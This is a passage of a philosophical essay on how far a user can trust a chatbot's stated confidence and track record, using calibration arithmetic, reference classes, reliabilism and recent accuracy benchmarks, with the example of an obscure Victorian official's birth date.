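"I am 80% sure" is itself an unsourced assertion, this time about the chatbot. Suppose the visitor thinks it equally likely that the chatbot really is right 80% of the time when it says this about such dates and that it is right only half the time. She should then be

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.5=65\%$$

sure of the date. Asking the chatbot how sure it is of its 80% would only get her another number of the same kind.

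People do rely on probabilities without knowing the reasons behind them. Hardly anyone who takes an umbrella because of a 70% chance of rain could explain the forecast. But people can see whether it rained, and they would soon stop listening to a forecaster if it rained on only 40% of the days she gave a 70% chance. They therefore have grounds for trusting her numbers, even if they don't know her grounds for each forecast. Somebody who follows Burge might say that the visitor needs no such grounds, and may accept the 80% unless she has stronger reasons not to. But she has such reasons if she knows that later training can inflate confidence and that a third of the models in *ConfidenceBench* did worse than a random guesser who admitted to guessing.

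Her grounds for trusting the chatbot's confidence must also concern questions like hers. Moon corrected his models' confidence using the answers to one set of quiz questions, then applied the correction to a second set, whose subjects ranged evenly from famous to obscure. The answers then rated more than 75% likely to be right were right less than 75% of the time, and the models would have scored better by declining every question. When he applied a correction from the second set to the first, the models became too cautious. A chatbot that is well calibrated on capital cities may therefore be badly calibrated on harbour officials.

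Even if the 80% is reliable for dates of this kind, she can't tell from it how to combine the answer with other evidence. A second source that also gives 3 May with 80% confidence adds a good deal if it is independent, but nothing if both took the date from the 1891 history. She can distinguish these cases only by knowing where each source got the date, since the percentages are the same in both.

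Some philosophers also think that belief requires more than a high probability. On what they call the Lockean thesis, to believe something is to give it a probability above some threshold. Hannes Leitgeb's Humean thesis adds that the probability must stay above the threshold when the person takes into account anything else she doesn't reject. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn this into a measure for AI. For a claim $P$ that a model treats as true, stability is the share of other claims $x$, among those the model doesn't treat as false, for which

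$$\Pr(P\mid x)>t.$$

In one hypothetical case, a model finds "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally probable but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The claim about Oslo is then more fragile, although its probability is the same.

They estimated these probabilities for 12 open models with classifiers that read the models' internal activity. A claim's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When they argued with the models about claims with similar probabilities, the less stable claims shifted more on average in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. A single percentage therefore leaves out how stable a claim is, which a listener might want to know. But stability only measures how well a claim fits with the others a model accepts, and a set of mistakes copied from one bad local history could fit together very well.

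Lotteries suggest that even high, well-calibrated confidence can fall short of knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million tickets can be 99.9999% sure that it lost, and her confidence is perfectly calibrated. Yet until she hears the result, it seems wrong to say that she knows it lost, and she would be foolish to tear it up. When she reads the winning number in the newspaper, she does seem to know, even though newspapers misprint things more often than once in a million. Unlike the odds, the newspaper report depends on which ticket won. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this, but on almost any explanation, the visitor could have a trustworthy 99% probability for the date and still not be entitled to say that she knows it.

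She may not need to know it to decide about the plaque, because the arithmetic of the scoring rule applies to that decision too. If putting up a wrong plaque would be nine times as bad as putting up a right one would be good, she should order the plaque only if she is more than 90% sure. With a reliable probability, she could decide without knowing where the date came from. But to rely on the chatbot's 90%, she would need to know how often it had been right when it said 90% about people as obscure as the deputy harbour master.

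## Does a track record supply the missing warrant?

The visitor could look at how often the chatbot has been right before, instead of asking it how sure it is. People choose plumbers and doctors this way, and they don't expect the plumber to explain how he knows which valve is stuck.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. (This is the Alvin Goldman who invented Sally and her broccoli.) The question is at least as old as Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. He lists five places where she might find them:

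1. The arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Whether other experts agree with one side.
3. What third parties think of each expert, including the degrees and licences they have awarded.
4. Signs of self-interest or bias.
5. Each expert's track record.

The first four give the visitor little help with a chatbot. Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something when one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none. But he warns that quick, smooth replies may show only practice, and a chatbot's replies are nearly always quick and smooth. A second source's agreement adds nothing if it would have agreed whether or not the first was right. Chatbots have no credentials in parish history, and the company's interest in selling subscriptions gives it no reason to prefer one birthday over another.

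Goldman thinks a track record may be a layperson's best evidence, but it's unclear how she can check an expert's answers if she doesn't know the subject. He replies that anybody may later be able to judge a statement that only experts can judge today. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such things right must know something that others don't, especially if there are too many possible answers for lucky guesses. For example, a chatbot that knew the years in which three people were born but guessed the days would get all three birth dates right about once in 49 million attempts.

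He admits that laypeople seldom have such records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right. The visitor has a further difficulty, because waiting won't show whether the chatbot is right about a birth in 1824. Someone has to find the register to check the date, and nobody can check the answer about the breakfast.

### Three hundred right answers

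Suppose somebody patient checks 300 of the chatbot's claims and finds no mistakes. If the chatbot makes mistakes at a rate $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. For an error rate of 1%, this is

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.049.$$

An error rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Statisticians express this by saying, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. After $n$ clean checks, the limit is

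$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Thirty checks with no mistakes put the error rate below about 10%, and ten put it only below 26%. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. So three exact birthdays are enough to show that a chatbot isn't merely guessing, but showing that it is seldom wrong takes hundreds of checks.

The calculation assumes that the next question comes from the same population as the 300. Suppose one question in 200 is about somebody as obscure as the deputy harbour master, and the chatbot gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is 0.25%, so it has a 47% chance of answering 300 random questions without a mistake. The conclusion that it errs less than 1% of the time would be correct, but the chatbot would still have only a 50% chance of answering the visitor's question correctly.

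People check what is easy to check, so the answers they check are often less representative than a random sample. Most easily checked facts are ones that many people have written about, and models do best on those. A long run of correct answers may therefore come almost entirely from questions about well-documented subjects such as the Berlin Wall.

### Which record applies

Her question about the harbour master's birthday is a factual question, a history question, a date-of-birth question and a question about a minor Victorian official. To use invented figures, a chatbot might get 95% of factual questions right, 90% of history questions, 75% of dates of birth and 50% of those for minor officials. All four records would be accurate and cover her question, but each would give a different probability that the man was born on 3 May. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem.

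Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. That is sensible, but a narrower class has fewer checked answers, and the narrowest contains only the question itself. The class should also group questions by what affects the chatbot's accuracy, so narrowing it to officials born on a Monday would not help. The amount of writing about a subject probably matters more than the subject itself, given what Davidson and colleagues found about share prices and lottery numbers. Questions about the French Revolution and the deputy harbour master are both history questions, but the chatbot's record on the first is little evidence of its accuracy on the second.

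A test from October 2026 gives real figures. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on answers about 63 close races in the American midterm elections. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a firm called Dewey Digital to question seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two that are part of Google's search engine. The firm took the questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by the time of the report. The error rate depends on which answers one counts and what one counts as a mistake:

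| Answers | What counts as a mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| How to vote | Something that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step | 5.9% |
| How to vote | A stated fact that was wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| How to vote, ChatGPT only | A wrong or outdated answer | 1 in 10 |
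| How to vote, Copilot only | A wrong or outdated answer | 1 in 4 |
| How to vote, Claude only | A wrong or outdated answer | 1 in 3 |

Error rates of 6%, 14% and 33% are all accurate answers to the question of how often AI is wrong about voting. Gardner concludes that the choice of service matters more than the choice of question. If all seven services gave equal numbers of answers about how to vote, the four services missing from the table were wrong only about 7% of the time. The services also refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

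These figures describe systems that cite web pages, so they reflect how well the systems search as well as what their models learned in training. A model may also behave differently in a company's app than through the interface the company sells to programmers, which may lack some of the app's safeguards, so a track record from one doesn't fully apply to the other.

Other tests that autumn gave different results. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. These results needn't conflict, because an incomplete answer isn't necessarily false,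 and a chatbot has many more chances to make a mistake in a voter guide than in an answer about opening hours.

A record also needs something to compare it with. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the important comparison is with existing search tools, which were never perfect either. That comparison helps someone choose a tool, but it doesn't tell her whether to believe a particular answer, since the better tool may still be wrong a quarter of the time.

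### Spot-checks

Hardly anyone has time for 300 checks, so most people ask about things they already know and, if the answers are right, trust the source on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", though he doesn't mean the match between confidence and accuracy. He says it works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source were reliable only on the things the reader already knew.

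His exchanges with ChatGPT 3.5 show how the method can fail. He first asked about inductive risk, a much-discussed idea about how the cost of a mistake should affect how much evidence scientists demand, and the answer could be pretty good. He then asked how inductive risk was related to the obscure James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. ChatGPT had said it had no information when he asked about the thesis on its own, but now it produced several paragraphs, often terrible ones. Sometimes it credited the thesis to a James, a Rudner and a Douglas, which would sound plausible to a reader who had just confirmed its account of inductive risk.

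In this case the spot-check did harm, because it gave the reader a reason to trust ChatGPT and gave ChatGPT material from which to invent an answer. Magnus explains that a chatbot responds to the whole conversation, so earlier questions can lead it into errors it would not have made in a new conversation.

Another reason to doubt his coincidence argument when the source is a chatbot is that the reader and the chatbot tend to know about the same things. A philosopher is more likely to know about inductive risk than about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis because people have written much more about inductive risk, and the chatbot's training text has the same imbalance. A reader who spot-checks the chatbot against what they already know therefore tends to test it on topics where it is likely to be right. A retired postman is different because he may know a great deal about the port that isn't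 in anything the visitor has read.

Magnus's example worked from ChatGPT's release until the end of 2023, but it doesn't show how often current models would make the same mistake. In the factual tests below, current models still answer questions they should decline, although those tests don't ask an easier question about a neighbouring topic before an obscure one.

The visitor can improve her spot-checks by starting a fresh conversation for each one and asking about people as obscure as the deputy harbour master. She can also invent an official with a believable name and ask when he was born. If the chatbot gives a date, she knows it will give one even when it has no information. If it declines, that is mildly reassuring, but it may still have guessed the deputy harbour master's date.

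### A record of 6,000 questions

AI companies and their critics keep much larger records than any user could. AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in six broad subject areas. An AI program wrote them from authoritative academic and industry sources.

When the test was released, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, each answering 39% of the questions correctly. The "hallucination rate" was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals and partly right answers. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of the questions wrongly (0.81 × 61%), and Grok 4 about 39%.

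A reader who has just received a definite answer needs yet another figure, the share of definite answers that are right. Leaving out the partly right ones, it was

$$\frac{39}{39+49}\approx44\%$$

for GPT-5 and about 50% for Grok 4. For Claude Fable 5.1 in late 2026, the 68% right and roughly 22% wrong estimated from its published scores give about 76%. That is a great improvement on hard questions, although the benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, so the comparison is only rough. But on the same estimate its hallucination rate was about 69%, between the rates for GPT-5 and Grok 4, so it did better because it knew more.

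Overall scores can hide large differences between subjects, and The Decoder reports that the study warns against relying on them alone. Its article reproduces a chart of how 24 models did in each of the six areas when the test came out. Someone with a legal question should therefore look at a model's score in law, even if another model has a better average. The article also notes that larger models tended to be more accurate but didn't necessarily have lower hallucination rates.

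The visitor can learn less from these scores, because the test covers economically relevant subjects, which probably don't include the birthdays of minor port officials. Its questions also come from authoritative sources, so somebody thought every fact in it was worth publishing. She doesn't know whether the chatbot's chance of answering her question correctly is higher than its 76% score, because the test questions are hard, or lower, because hers is more obscure.

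### Why tests of history disagree

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five tests of how well language models do history. Models appear to be as good as experts on the leading tests but fail badly on others. Hutchinson finds that performance drops sharply as the tests move from questions the models may have met in training to ones they haven't, from Western history to the rest of the world, and from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones.

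The first change matters because test questions often end up on the web with their answers, and developers train on the web. Suppose a model has already seen 60% of a test's questions and gets all of those right. If its total score is 90%, it got

$$\frac{0.90-0.60}{0.40}=75\%$$

of the new questions right. There is nothing wrong with a model having read a fact in training, since that is how it learns facts. The trouble is that the test questions have had extra practice, so they no longer represent the facts nobody asks about.

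The other two changes also matter for the visitor's question. Davidson and colleagues found that models often recognise a correct figure they can't produce, so a test with four printed options may overestimate how well a model would do without them. If the port is in a country with few historians writing in English, scores on Western history could mislead her too.

Hutchinson also concludes that historical reasoning is still beyond the leading models. He submitted the paper in November 2025, so his conclusion is weak evidence about models released since then. The reasons why tests disagree should apply for longer, because a new model can also be trained on test questions or do better when questions are multiple-choice.

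### Old records and interested record-keepers

Goldman allows trust to pass from a proven expert to the people she trains, because they probably learned her methods. The case for extending trust from one version of a chatbot to the next is weaker, because a company can change the training text, the reward for guessing or the hidden instructions without telling users. Jackson and colleagues placed both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, the latter on its minimal setting, among the models with more knowledge, but they rated GPT-5.1 as higher in reliability and GPT-5 as lower. Part of the difference may come from the setting, in which case a track record has to specify the setting as well as the model's name.

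If the visitor checked ten answers a week, she would need thirty weeks to reach 300, and the company might well have replaced the model by then. A benchmark's owners can run all 6,000 questions on a new model as soon as it comes out. But better answers to familiar questions don't always show general improvement. Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly denounced, engineers may have fixed only that answer.

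Who scores the AI's answers also matters. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose more promising drugs to study, which could explain some of the difference, but a reader would still want to know who paid. An AI developer has a similar incentive to be selective about which test results it publishes. Artificial Analysis says it conducts all its evaluations independently, which is better, but an independent evaluator still chooses which questions to ask.

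A user's own memory is also a biased record, because she finds out about a mistake only when something exposes it. If the chatbot gives her a wrong date and nobody corrects it, she will remember the answer as helpful.

### Is a reliable process enough?

Suppose someone overcame all these problems and measured the chatbot's reliability on exactly the right kind of question. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, a view Goldman set out in a 1979 essay. Marchal and colleagues cite that essay for the view that AI systems needn't understand truth or intend anything to produce "justified outputs", so long as they reliably track the truth. If they are right, we can believe a chatbot that has proved reliable without seeing the parish register, just as we can believe a good thermometer without further evidence of the temperature.

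The best-known objection is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York. His belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but he seems irrational to hold it. A track record removes this difficulty. If Norman had a notebook showing that his last 300 visions were right, he would have a good reason to believe the next one, even if he had no idea how his clairvoyance worked. The reliabilist reply is therefore stronger when reliability has been measured, though it then works by giving the believer a reason of the kind Hume wanted. Al-Shāfiʿī would still have objected. He rejected a report from an entirely trustworthy man because nobody knew the man's source.

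Goldman has an example that partly supports al-Shāfiʿī. A driver is resting in her parked car with her eyes closed and hears a man describing the make and colour of each passing car. She has some right to believe him. Then she opens her eyes and sees he is blindfolded. Suppose he has described thousands of cars correctly on other days. She still shouldn't believe him, because he got those right by looking. The chatbot is in much the same position when the visitor asks about the harbour master's breakfast. Nobody recorded it, so even a 99% success rate on recorded facts gives the visitor no reason to believe the answer.

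A reliabilist can reply that describing cars blindfolded is a different process from describing them by sight, and has a much worse record. That is correct, but the driver has to see the blindfold to know which record to use. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raise a general version of this objection to reliabilism. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, some broad and some narrow, and a reliabilist has to explain which type determines whether the belief is justified. This is the reference-class problem again, applied to justification.

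In the most favourable case for the track record, the visitor picks 40 people at random from the parish register, asks the chatbot when each was born, and finds that it gets all 40 right. That puts its error rate for people in this register below about 7%, which is good enough for her plaque. But she needs this result only if the deputy harbour master's page is missing, since otherwise she could look him up in the register herself. If the page went missing last year, after someone had put a transcript of the whole register online, the chatbot is probably as reliable about him as about the other 40. If it went missing in 1850, the local historian never saw it either, and the chatbot's success with the other pages is almost no evidence about this one. Her 40 checks would have come out the same either way, so she has to find out when the page disappeared and whether anybody had copied it.
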